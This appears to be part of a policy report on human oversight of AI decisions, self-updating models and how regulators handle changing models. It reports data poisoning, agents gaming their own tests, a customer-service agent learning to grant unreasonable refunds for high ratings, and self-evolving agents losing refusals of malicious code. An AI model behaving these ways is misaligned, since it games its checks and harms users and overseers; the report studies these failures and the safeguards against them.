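Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human oversight in hiring and lending, two uses of AI that the AI Act classes as high-risk. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), they recruited 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a generic AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair.

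The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair AI and the generic one. Their oversight did not prevent discrimination when they used the generic AI. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but the participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also showed a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation. The study is strong evidence on this point because its participants did such work for a living. It also suggests that a lender will reduce discrimination more by fixing its model than by asking loan officers to compensate for the model's bias.

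An American experiment found a larger effect. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates of different races with equally good résumés. Participants chose candidates of all races at equal rates when they had no AI or an AI with no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. Some followed a biased AI even though they thought its recommendations were poor. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, which suggests that the problem can be at least partly remedied.

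#### Training, experience and automation bias

Automation bias was a concern in aviation long before AI law addressed it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave participants a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid did worse on the monitoring task than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it.

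Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

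Article 14 of the AI Act relies partly on making overseers aware of this tendency, but awareness may not be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to assess its output critically. All of them diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether training reduces the bias, but it does show that 20 hours of training did not eliminate it.

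In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions. Participants who had to correct any error they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. This suggests that a five-minute override form gives the lender's officer a reason not to find mistakes. The experiment also found that people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who liked it.

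Overseeing an AI agent is different because the overseer has to follow a series of actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) examined how people supervise its coding agent. New users let the agent act without asking for permission in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. These figures do not measure how many harmful actions either group stopped. Mistakes in software development also usually do less harm than mistakes in lending, because a programmer can undo most of them.

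### Green's case against relying on the overseer

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues that laws requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys them. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, but that the research mostly shows they cannot.

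Green's second point is that such a policy can make a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When people object that an algorithm is inaccurate or unjust, a government agency can answer that a human always makes the final decision. The objections then lose much of their force, even though nobody has fixed the algorithm.

The requirement also moves blame down to the employee who signed the decision. When a system harms someone, its vendor and the managers who bought it can both point to that employee. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that title, because the nearest human absorbs the responsibility as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. At the lender, the records would list the officer with 30 seconds per file, not the engineer who set up the nightly retraining, as the person who refused each weekly-paid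 applicant. Gaube and colleagues similarly worry about an "illusion of human control", which arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

Green would shift the burden to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This addresses the problem of false reassurance better than another warning to front-line staff would. However, a review before adoption covers only the version that exists at the time, which nightly retraining would soon replace.

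### When oversight has worked

The best evidence that human oversight can work comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible mistreatment to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to show wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They departed from it even when this required a supervisor's approval.

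Unlike the lender's officer, these employees had spoken to the person who made the report and could look up the family's records, so they could assess the risk without relying on the score. They were also handling real cases, whereas most laboratory participants have little at stake. The study shows that people can sometimes resist a faulty score, but it does not show that these employees caught every one.

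Interface design can encourage this kind of independent judgment. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested interfaces that made people think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or delaying the AI's. Participants using these interfaces followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the advice with only an explanation, but they also liked these interfaces least. A company that chose software by staff preference would therefore tend to choose a less effective interface.

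Johann Laux, a legal scholar, takes Green's evidence as a reason to build institutions that check the overseers. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that democracies guard against incompetent or dishonest judges and officials by limiting their terms, having several people decide together, and allowing others to challenge the result. He thinks AI overseers should work under similar constraints, with someone checking how well they perform.

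Airports already do something like this. Security software inserts fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays to measure how many each screener finds. A lender that planted altered files in the same way should also count the sound scores its officer overturns, because the formula above requires both figures. If the officer does more harm than good, the lender can change the task or stop presenting the officer's review as a safeguard.

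Green and these critics agree on more than their titles suggest, since both would reject a policy that simply adds a person and assumes the person will be effective. They differ mainly on whether enough organisations will pay for the design and testing that make oversight work. Given the evidence from hiring and lending, an organisation that has not tested its overseers should assume that they miss most of what it hopes they will catch.

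### Doubts among financial regulators in 2026

Banks were among the first to say they could not keep a person involved in everything AI does. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) describes three meetings in late 2025 at which banks and insurers said that AI agents challenged the idea of a "human in the loop". Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what a whole system may do. In the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an advisory group of outside experts similarly said that keeping a human in the loop may become "increasingly strained" as firms adopt agents. Firms have an interest in cheaper controls, so their complaint alone is weak evidence.

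Officials then began to say much the same. In May, Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives of the Bank of England and the FSB considered overall accountability more important than checks on individual outputs. The officials quoted in the article said such checks are inadequate for managing the risks of generative AI, and that firms should instead make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process.

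The FSB's draft guidance followed on 10 June. It warned that AI agents "pose a distinct challenge for human oversight" because they might depart from a firm's intentions before staff notice or can step in (The Star, *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*, 2026). At the end of the month Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, went further in a speech to central bankers. She argued in *Agents of change* (2026) that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic", and that existing rules had not been written with autonomous agents in mind. Seers described this in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* as a potential shift for the Bank, which had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient.

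None of these officials proposed leaving people out. The FSB's draft still recommends that a person approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as those on health insurance claims. It also lists ways for customers to appeal decisions such as a refused loan, and "kill switches" that halt a system. Even where machines do most of the monitoring, the firm and its staff remain accountable. The guidance is not binding. The FSB published a final version in October 2026, according to a Bank of Japan notice.

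The doubts about human oversight are strongest for agents that trade or make payments within seconds. A consumer can usually wait a day for a loan decision, so a lender cannot argue that the technology is too fast for a person to review its refusals. The lender could still object that proper review is expensive, but regulators need not accept that argument.

### A change that no single file reveals

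Even an officer with ample time, training and authority would have trouble noticing the effects of a bad update. Suppose the lender's old model approved 70% of weekly-paid applicants and the new one approves 60%. An officer who handles 20 such applicants a day should expect 14 approvals under the old model and 12 under the new one. But chance alone would produce 12 or fewer approvals on about 23% of days under the old model, so even an officer who counted carefully would have no good reason to report a problem.

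The same change is obvious across the whole lender only because a person can see more cases together. Among 2,000 weekly-paid applicants, approvals would fall from about 1,400 to 1,200. If the mix of applicants stayed steady, chance would typically move that total by only about 20 in either direction.

Telling the officer about the update would help a little. In its draft, the FSB asks firms whose models keep updating to monitor them more intensively and alert the relevant staff to changes. An officer who knew about the new version might check the day's refusals more carefully, but would still have only one score per file.

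The model's scores can also change the officer's own sense of which applicants to worry about. After some weeks of seeing low scores for applicants who are paid weekly, the officer may start to treat weekly pay as a warning sign, and may keep doing so after the lender corrects the model.

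## How can a model update itself, and what goes wrong?

A model that learns while in use can become biased by records that its own decisions shaped. An AI system can change without a person's approval in four common ways. Some systems retrain on a schedule, as the hypothetical lender's does every night. Others learn from each new example as it arrives, and others train on users' reactions to their output. Language-model agents can also rewrite their own memory, tools, workflow or weights. All four methods can make a system worse while the figures its operators watch stay steady or improve.

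### Learning from every new example

In online learning, a model adjusts its parameters each time a new example arrives. The basic rule is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

Here θ(t) stands for the model's parameters after *t* updates, and θ(t+1) for the parameters after one more. The loss L measures how wrong the model is on the latest example. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. Because of the minus sign, each parameter moves in the direction that reduces the loss. The developer chooses the learning rate η, a small positive number that sets the size of the step.

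Suppose a model has a single parameter, its estimate of the share of borrowers in a certain group who default. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, so the gradient is twice the difference. Suppose the estimate is 8% and the learning rate η is 0.01. If the next borrower repays, the gradient is 2 × (0.08 − 0) = 0.16, and the estimate falls by 0.0016 to 7.84%. If the borrower defaults, the gradient is 2 × (0.08 − 1) = −1.84, and the estimate rises by 0.0184 to 9.84%. A default moves the estimate 11.5 times as far as a repayment does. If the true rate is 8%, repayments are also 11.5 times as common, so the movements cancel out on average.

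Anyone who can insert false examples can exploit this rule, an attack called data poisoning. Two false defaults in a row would raise the estimate from 8% to 11.6%. If the lender refuses everyone with a predicted default rate above 10%, that would shut out the whole group. With a learning rate of 0.002, the estimate would rise only to about 8.4%, but the model would also follow real changes more slowly, needing about 350 loans instead of 35 to close half the gap between its estimate and a new true rate. The equation has no term for whether an example is honest, so the developer can only balance the risk of poisoning against the risk of slow updates, or check the data separately.

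AI agents that learn while they serve users have the same weakness. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how hostile conversations become material for an agent's next update. Once the agent stores that update, an attack in one conversation can affect every later one, and agents that share updates can spread the damage to each other.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the standard example of poisoning, though a weaker one than its reputation suggests. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, promising that it would get smarter as people chatted with it, and withdrew it soon afterwards because it was posting racist messages. Fortune (2016) traced at least part of the problem to a design that repeated users' statements. IFLScience likewise blamed a function that copied whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and the lack of a filter for bigotry.

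The AI Incident Database also reports that users of the message board 4chan exploited this function in a coordinated attack, but adds that Tay repeated some of their language unprompted. This suggests that Tay retained something from its conversations, though not necessarily by changing its parameters, since a bot can also reuse phrases from a stored log. The case is therefore poor evidence about gradient updates, but it did cause public harm and shows how quickly strangers can manipulate a system that reuses their words.

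Honest data can also damage a model by making it forget. Suppose one parameter works best at 2 for mortgages and at 4 for car loans, and the loss for each is the squared distance from its best value. An even mix of loans brings the parameter to about 3, with a loss of 1 on each kind. If the lender then handles only car loans for a month, the parameter moves towards 4, so the loss on car loans falls towards 0 while the loss on mortgages rises towards 4. The update rule does not account for the rise in mortgage loss, because L measures only the loss on the latest example.

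Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, updated a language model's weights on one text passage after another to test whether it forgot earlier ones. After each update, they asked the model questions about all the earlier passages. Its accuracy on those passages declined gradually as the updates accumulated but never collapsed completely. Their system had no built-in protection against forgetting. *STABLE* (2025) adds a check to their system that measures each update before accepting it, and blocks or scales down those that would overwrite too much.

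### Retraining on a schedule

In scheduled retraining, a job collects recent records, trains a candidate version and tests it on records not used in training. If the candidate does at least as well as the current model, the job installs it, which is called automatic promotion. Unlike online learning, this method produces a separate, frozen version that a person could examine. Suppose the lender still has no reviewer but has added an automatic test to its nightly job.

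The lender refuses any applicant whose predicted chance of default is above 10%. In one group, 8% of applicants would default, so the lender should approve them, but the model predicts 12%. This error could happen by chance alone. If the lender based its first estimate on 50 borrowers from the group, it would typically see four defaults, but it would have about a one in five chance of seeing six or more, which gives an estimate of at least 12%. With ten such groups, the lender should expect to shut out about two by accident.

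The table shows what happens when 10,000 people apply, assuming that the model is exactly right about everyone outside the group.

| | Other applicants | The group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Predicted default rate | 5% | 12% |
| True default rate | 5% | 8% |
| Loans granted | 9,000 | 0 |
| Defaults the lender sees | About 450 | None |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 0 | About 920 |

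The model predicted 450 defaults among the approved loans, and about 450 occurred, so its accuracy looks excellent. The automatic test also uses approved loans, so a candidate that repeats the error passes every night. Retraining adds thousands of records about other applicants but none about the group, so nothing corrects the 12%. This is a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs shape the data it later learns from.

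If the model instead underestimates the group's default rate, data from new loans will correct it. Suppose the true rate is 12% and the model predicts 8%, so the lender approves the loans. After 1,000 of them, it would have about 120 defaults instead of the expected 80. Chance typically moves such a total by only about 10, so the lender could tell that the prediction was too low.

Dropping old data does not reliably fix the problem. If the job trains only on the past year's records, the six early defaults eventually drop out of the training data, and the model has to estimate the group's risk from applicants who resemble its members in other ways. The new estimate might be more or less accurate, and the lender would still have no way to tell.

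A better remedy is to approve a random sample of the people the model would refuse, which a job that only retrains and promotes models would never do. If the lender approved 50 such members of the group each month, it would expect four defaults if the true default rate is 8% and six if it is 12%, which is too small a difference to tell the two rates apart. It would need roughly 1,000 such loans for a clear answer, or 20 months of sampling plus the time that loans take to go bad. The sample costs the lender little if the model is wrong, because the loans then meet the lender's own standard.

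#### When a system supplies its own evidence

The lender's figures are calculated, not taken from a real bank. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest laboratory parallel. Language models spent ten rounds writing programs to play Atari video games. In each round, the model could revise both its program and the tests used to judge it. The researchers also scored every program on games the model could not see.

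Six of the seven models ended with programs that lost at Pong by 21 points to nil, slightly worse than random play. Those six programs scored between 83% and 100% on the models' own tests. Such scores don't require cheating, because a model that misunderstands the game can write the same misunderstanding into its tests, just as the lender's test contains only the applicants its model already favours.

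Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical limit on such self-checks. Let α be the chance that a check rejects a sound candidate, and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Then

α + β ≥ 1 − TV.

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the available evidence looks in the two cases. It runs from 0, when the evidence looks the same, to 1, when the evidence is always enough to tell the two cases apart. At the lender, the approved loans look the same whether the refused group's true default rate is 8% or 12%. TV is therefore 0, and the two error rates add up to at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. More nights of testing would not help, because the missing information is about people who never received a loan.

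### Training on users' reactions

Many systems collect ratings, clicks or thumbs-up votes, and developers can train a model to produce more of what earned good reactions. These reactions are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wants. Because training rewards the proxy, it also rewards behaviour that pleases people without helping them.

Suppose a support chatbot gives two kinds of answers. Candid answers solve the customer's problem 80% of the time and get a thumbs-up 60% of the time. Flattering answers solve only 50% of problems but get a thumbs-up 75% of the time. At first, one answer in ten is flattering, so the chatbot solves 77% of problems and has an approval rate of 61.5%. Training on approval then makes nine answers in ten flattering, which raises the approval rate to 73.5% but lowers the share of problems solved to 53%. A manager who sees only the approval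 rate would think the update had worked.

This failure has reached the public, as with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows in more detail how it can develop, using a simulated customer service agent. The agent stored its past cases and their ratings in memory, while the model's weights stayed fixed. The researchers ran it for 100 rounds and tested it on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when unsafe responses suddenly became much more common. The logs showed that the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund request. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

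A test with one simulated agent and ten queries shows that this can happen, but not how often. In a larger test, Shao and colleagues gave seven models 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and feedback. On average, the models followed the past pattern against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases. In one case, a medical agent whose history favoured reassurance advised a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the histories, no model behaved unsafely. But the researchers wrote the histories to contain misleading patterns, so the 71.8% is not an estimate of how often a working agent would go wrong.

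Instructing the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently reduced the rate to 51.4%. Checking real outcomes, such as whether the customer had to call again, would address the cause more directly, because the agent would then have evidence that a pleasing answer had failed.

### Agents that rewrite themselves

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which a language-model agent generates experience, gets feedback on it and stores a lasting update. The update may change the agent's weights, or it may leave them fixed and change the agent's long-term memory, its tools or the interface that assembles its instructions. An agent counts as self-evolving only if it chooses its own goals, produces its own feedback or writes its own updates.

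#### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine is an experimental agent that improves its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impractical, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The agent rewrites the software around its language model, such as the tools for viewing and editing files, but the model itself does not change.

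The process starts with one simple coding agent in an archive. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those that score well and have produced few descendants. The chosen agent studies the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the copy on ten programming tasks, then on more if it does well. It discards copies that no longer run or can no longer edit code, and adds the rest to the archive.

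After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the original. On a second set of tasks, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had given itself more precise editing tools and had started making several attempts at each task and choosing the best. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also did better on Polyglot, so it was not simply memorising one test.

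Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change and found no harmful behaviour. But they warn that if an agent optimises only for a benchmark that does not measure safety, it could introduce security holes or amplify a fault over successive generations. The agent could not alter the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive.

SEAL, a system from Zweiger and colleagues, changes the model's weights. The model reads a passage, writes notes on what follows from it, and then trains on those notes. The developers reward it for notes that improve its later answers, so it learns to write its own training material. After training directly on the passages, the model answered 33.5% of questions about them correctly. After training on SEAL's notes, it answered 47% correctly, slightly more than with notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger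 model. However, SEAL also gradually forgot earlier passages.

#### The misevolution experiments

Shao and colleagues call it "misevolution" when an agent's self-improvement goes wrong without an attacker. They measured agents' safety before and after the agents updated themselves on ordinary tasks such as programming. Two of the systems have similar names, but SEAgent operates a computer and changes its weights, while SE-Agent writes software and changes its memory.

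| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero Coder (7 billion parameters) | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow | Refusals of requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
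| Tools | Agents built on eight different models | Unsafe creation or reuse of their own tools | Not measured | 65.5% on average |

Absolute-Zero invents programming exercises and trains on its attempts to solve them. Its safety declined gradually over 200 training steps. SEAgent, which builds practice tasks from its recent failures, was far from safe to begin with, and its overall rate of unsafe actions rose after training. This result is more reliable than many in the field because fixed rules, rather than another AI model, determined whether the agent had completed an unsafe action. The unsafe rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving the puzzles that websites use to block bots.

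The memory result is the most striking because SE-Agent's weights did not change. After three rounds of summarising lessons from software repairs, it refused only about half of the malicious requests, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

AFlow searches for better ways to organise an agent's work. The workflow it arrived at generates three answers independently and selects the best, which looks harmless. But when someone asked for malicious code, the selection step could pick the most detailed answer, which was also the most dangerous.

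The tool experiments had no earlier version for comparison, so they show a high rate of unsafe behaviour but not a decline in safety. The figure of over 76% in the paper's introduction is the result for the worst model. In one example, an agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then reused it on medical records and left in the ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Agents were also poor at judging other people's tools. Shao and colleagues offered them 371 software projects with hidden malicious code, and the best model rejected only 7.3%. When explicitly asked to assess safety, the same model rejected 69%.

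Other repairs were less successful. Extra safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64%. Telling SE-Agent to treat its memories only as references raised its refusal rate to 66.9%, far below the original 99.4%. An organisation that finds such a fault would do better to return to the earlier version, if it has kept a copy.

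These laboratory experiments used models that newer ones have surpassed, and most measured whether an agent would refuse a malicious request. A credit-scoring model receives no such requests, so the percentages have little bearing on the lender. A before-and-after comparison also cannot show whether the agent's choice of its own data caused the decline or whether any further training would have done the same. Either way, someone approving an update cannot assume that the old version's good safety results apply to the new one, even when the update had nothing to do with safety.

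### Letting software decide which updates to keep

Researchers responded in 2026 with automated gates, which test each proposed change and block those that fail. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) sets out the main principle, that the authority to approve a lasting update should be separate from the ability to propose one. The proposed update should be kept separate from the active system until an independent person or system has assessed it. An update is still autonomous if the gate that approves it is fully automated.

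In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built a gate that checks the rules agents write for themselves after a failure. The gate tests a new rule by replaying up to three past failures and up to two cases that had gone well. It accepts the rule only if the score on a failure improves by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no measured score falls by that much. The agent can propose rules but cannot edit the gate or its test cases.

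During 16 test runs, the gate rejected 383 proposals based on such replays. Of these, 211 (55%) had fixed the problem that prompted them but damaged something that previously worked. A developer who checked only whether the fix worked would have accepted all 211. Some of these rejections may have been false alarms, since agents' results vary between attempts and a small drop can be chance. Agents with the gate and its repair process completed more tasks than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, though the difference was statistically clear in only two.

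This gate checks at most two protected cases per test, so it can easily miss damage elsewhere. It also puts a new rule into provisional use while testing it, so a bad rule can influence the agent's behaviour before the gate rejects it. That may be acceptable for an agent that edits files in a test environment, but for loan decisions the lender would need to run the trial on copies of past applications.

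Guo and colleagues' audit compares each new program with the current one on hidden games, and gives the model only its decision to accept or reject the change. On the game Breakout, programs by GPT-5.5 averaged 7.4 points without the audit and 15.2 with it. When the researchers also showed the model the audit's scores, the average was only 8.3. Each model had only three runs and the results varied widely, but the pattern supports keeping the test hidden from the model.

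Stricter checks on updates also block good changes. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, tested agents that wrote and revised their own trading instructions in a simulated market. Adding safeguards before each change cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. With or without the safeguards, the tests the agents ran before accepting a change agreed with its later results only about 56% of the time. The safeguards therefore helped mainly because the agents accepted fewer changes, rather than because they judged changes better.

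A gate that counts only how often agents forget something would also miss how much they lose. In the same experiments, agents updated with one method forgot slightly less often than agents that never updated (20.8% of cases against 23.6%). But when they did forget, they lost much more, and their losses in the worst tenth of cases were 70% higher.

A rule that rejects every weaker version of a model can block later improvements. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents, so such a rule would have ended that line before it produced the best agent. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping weaker versions for research without putting them into service.

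Even a good gate lets some harmful changes through if it reviews enough candidates. If one in ten of the lender's nightly candidates is harmful and the gate misses 5% of those, almost two harmful versions will go live each year. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a gate that sorts an unlimited series of changes into safe and unsafe cannot both keep its accumulated mistakes within bounds and go on accepting useful changes. The lender can ease the problem by retraining monthly instead of nightly, which gives the gate 12 chances a year to fail instead of 365.

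### The case for frequent updates

Freezing a model would prevent the failures that come from updating it, but it would not correct an error the model already contains, such as the lender's 12% estimate. It would also leave the model exposed to drift. If a large employer closes and the default rate in one group rises from 8% to 14%, a frozen model will still predict 8%, and the lender will keep approving the loans. Out of every 1,000 borrowers in that group, 140 will default instead of 80, which harms both the lender and the additional 60 borrowers, who have taken on debts they cannot repay.

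In *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids*, Nguyen, Raha and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of this argument, for robots that may work for years. Rooms, tasks and users change, and the robot's joints wear and its sensors lose accuracy, so a control program that suited the robot when it was new may no longer suit it. One robot can also contain too many separate models for engineers to update by hand. Nguyen and colleagues add that some forgetting is useful, because a robot with a replaced arm should not keep moving as if it had the old one. Their paper is a survey of research and does not measure how quickly robots in service decline.

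Fast updates can also repair harm. Once the payment company's faulty file is corrected, the lender's nightly training may undo the damage. A static model with the same fault would keep refusing people until somebody complained or found the pattern. But fast updates help only if the correct information has arrived. Defaults take months to appear in the records, so even nightly retraining would respond slowly to the employer's closure.

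Drift is a good reason to update a model, but the model may not be able to manage its own updates. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing the market after their agents had learned how it worked, then giving the agents two chances to learn from the new conditions. None of the nine methods that used past experience was reliably better at revising the outdated rules than an agent that never updated.

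Nguyen and colleagues also want to restrict self-updating, with people setting limits and a simulation testing each change before the robot adopts it. They find that developers increasingly put changes into small add-on modules instead of altering a robot's main weights. An engineer can then remove a faulty module without losing the rest of what the robot has learned.

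## What do regulators require when an approved model changes?

Regulators approve a tested version of a model. If the model keeps learning, the version in use soon differs from the one they approved. After a year of nightly retraining, the hypothetical lender's model would be 365 updates past the version in its test report. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes this mismatch at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A maker that wants to alter an approved device generally has to apply again.

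Having to apply again for each update slows releases. The FDA took a median of 162 days to authorise a machine learning-enabled medical device in 2024, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). A maker that waited that long for every update could release about two a year. Some changes to a maker's own product qualify for a faster route, which took a median of 29 days according to *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics. That is still far too slow for a model that retrains every night.

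Regulators have tried keeping adaptive models out of critical work, authorising future changes in advance, requiring a new assessment when a change is large enough, and having experts examine a system before launch. These approaches differ in whether a person must approve each new version.

### Excluding models that learn in use

The strictest proposal is Annex 22, a planned addition to the EU's good manufacturing practice, the rules for making medicines. According to *Good manufacturing practice*, a workshop notice from the European Medicines Agency, the draft advised against using "dynamic, adaptive and probabilistic models" in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or the integrity of records. A probabilistic model, such as a large language model, can give different answers to the same question.

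A factory could still use a static model, for instance to spot cracked vials in camera images. Under the draft, the factory would put the model, the surrounding system and the production process under change control, a formal procedure in which staff record and assess a change before making it. If the factory switched to vials made of slightly different glass, staff would have to decide whether to retest the model, even though nobody had altered it, and justify any decision not to.

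The draft would let engineers improve a factory's model by retraining a copy on new images, freezing it, testing it and installing it as a new static model. They could not let the installed model learn from the vials it inspects. Because the installed model stays fixed, an inspector could match it with the one in the test records, but its performance may drift between versions.

The main objection to the ban is that it depends on the type of model rather than the harm an error could do. A language model that prepares a record for a trained employee to check may well be less dangerous than a static model that passes or rejects vials on its own. Yet of the two, the draft would bar only the language model from critical work. EMA consulted on the draft in 2025, and the responses suggested support for allowing generative AI and language models in medicine manufacturing.

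EMA then began to reconsider, and held a two-day workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 to collect expert advice on a "risk-based approach", in which safeguards would depend on the danger of each use. It asked how a manufacturer could validate an adaptive model, and whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for such models whatever the safeguards. It also asked how guardrails, the controls that block or flag bad outputs, can stay effective when the underlying model changes. This is hard because a guardrail that catches the old version's typical errors may miss those of the new version.

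EMA expected the workshop to produce a report. When it announced the workshop, it was still considering the consultation responses, and the proposed ban was not binding.

### Authorising changes before anyone makes them

The FDA allows more change if the maker describes it beforehand. A 2022 law gave the agency explicit power to authorise a device together with a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes in it without a new application. The FDA's non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), divides the plan into three parts.

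In the first part, the description of modifications, the maker lists the specific changes it plans and the performance it expects from them. The maker also states how often updates will happen, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every hospital will receive the same version. If the model were adapted to each hospital, one authorisation would cover many different models.

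The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It covers the data, the retraining method, the tests and their pass marks, and how users will learn about the update. The maker must keep test data separate from training data. If a candidate version fails and the maker cannot resolve the problem, the maker must record the failure and leave the old version in place.

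The FDA also recommends comparing each proposed update with both the original device and the latest version. If updates were compared only with the latest version, small losses in performance could accumulate unnoticed. Suppose a test allows a loss of three percentage points, and five successive updates each lose two. Each update would pass, but the fifth would be ten points worse than the device the FDA authorised.

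The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, of the changes in combination, and of their effects on the rest of the device.

A plan cannot give a device a new intended use. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reports two of the FDA's examples. Under a plan, the maker of an intensive care alarm could retrain it to reduce false alarms, but would need a new application to make it predict a patient's decline. The maker of software that helps doctors assess skin lesions could make it work with more cameras, but could not offer it directly to patients.

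A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application. If the maker goes ahead without one, the FDA may seize the device or seek a court order.

#### Fibresolve, version 2

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised the software in 2024 with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under that plan. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

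Version 1 examined only chest scans. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If any of these is missing, the software uses version 1 instead.

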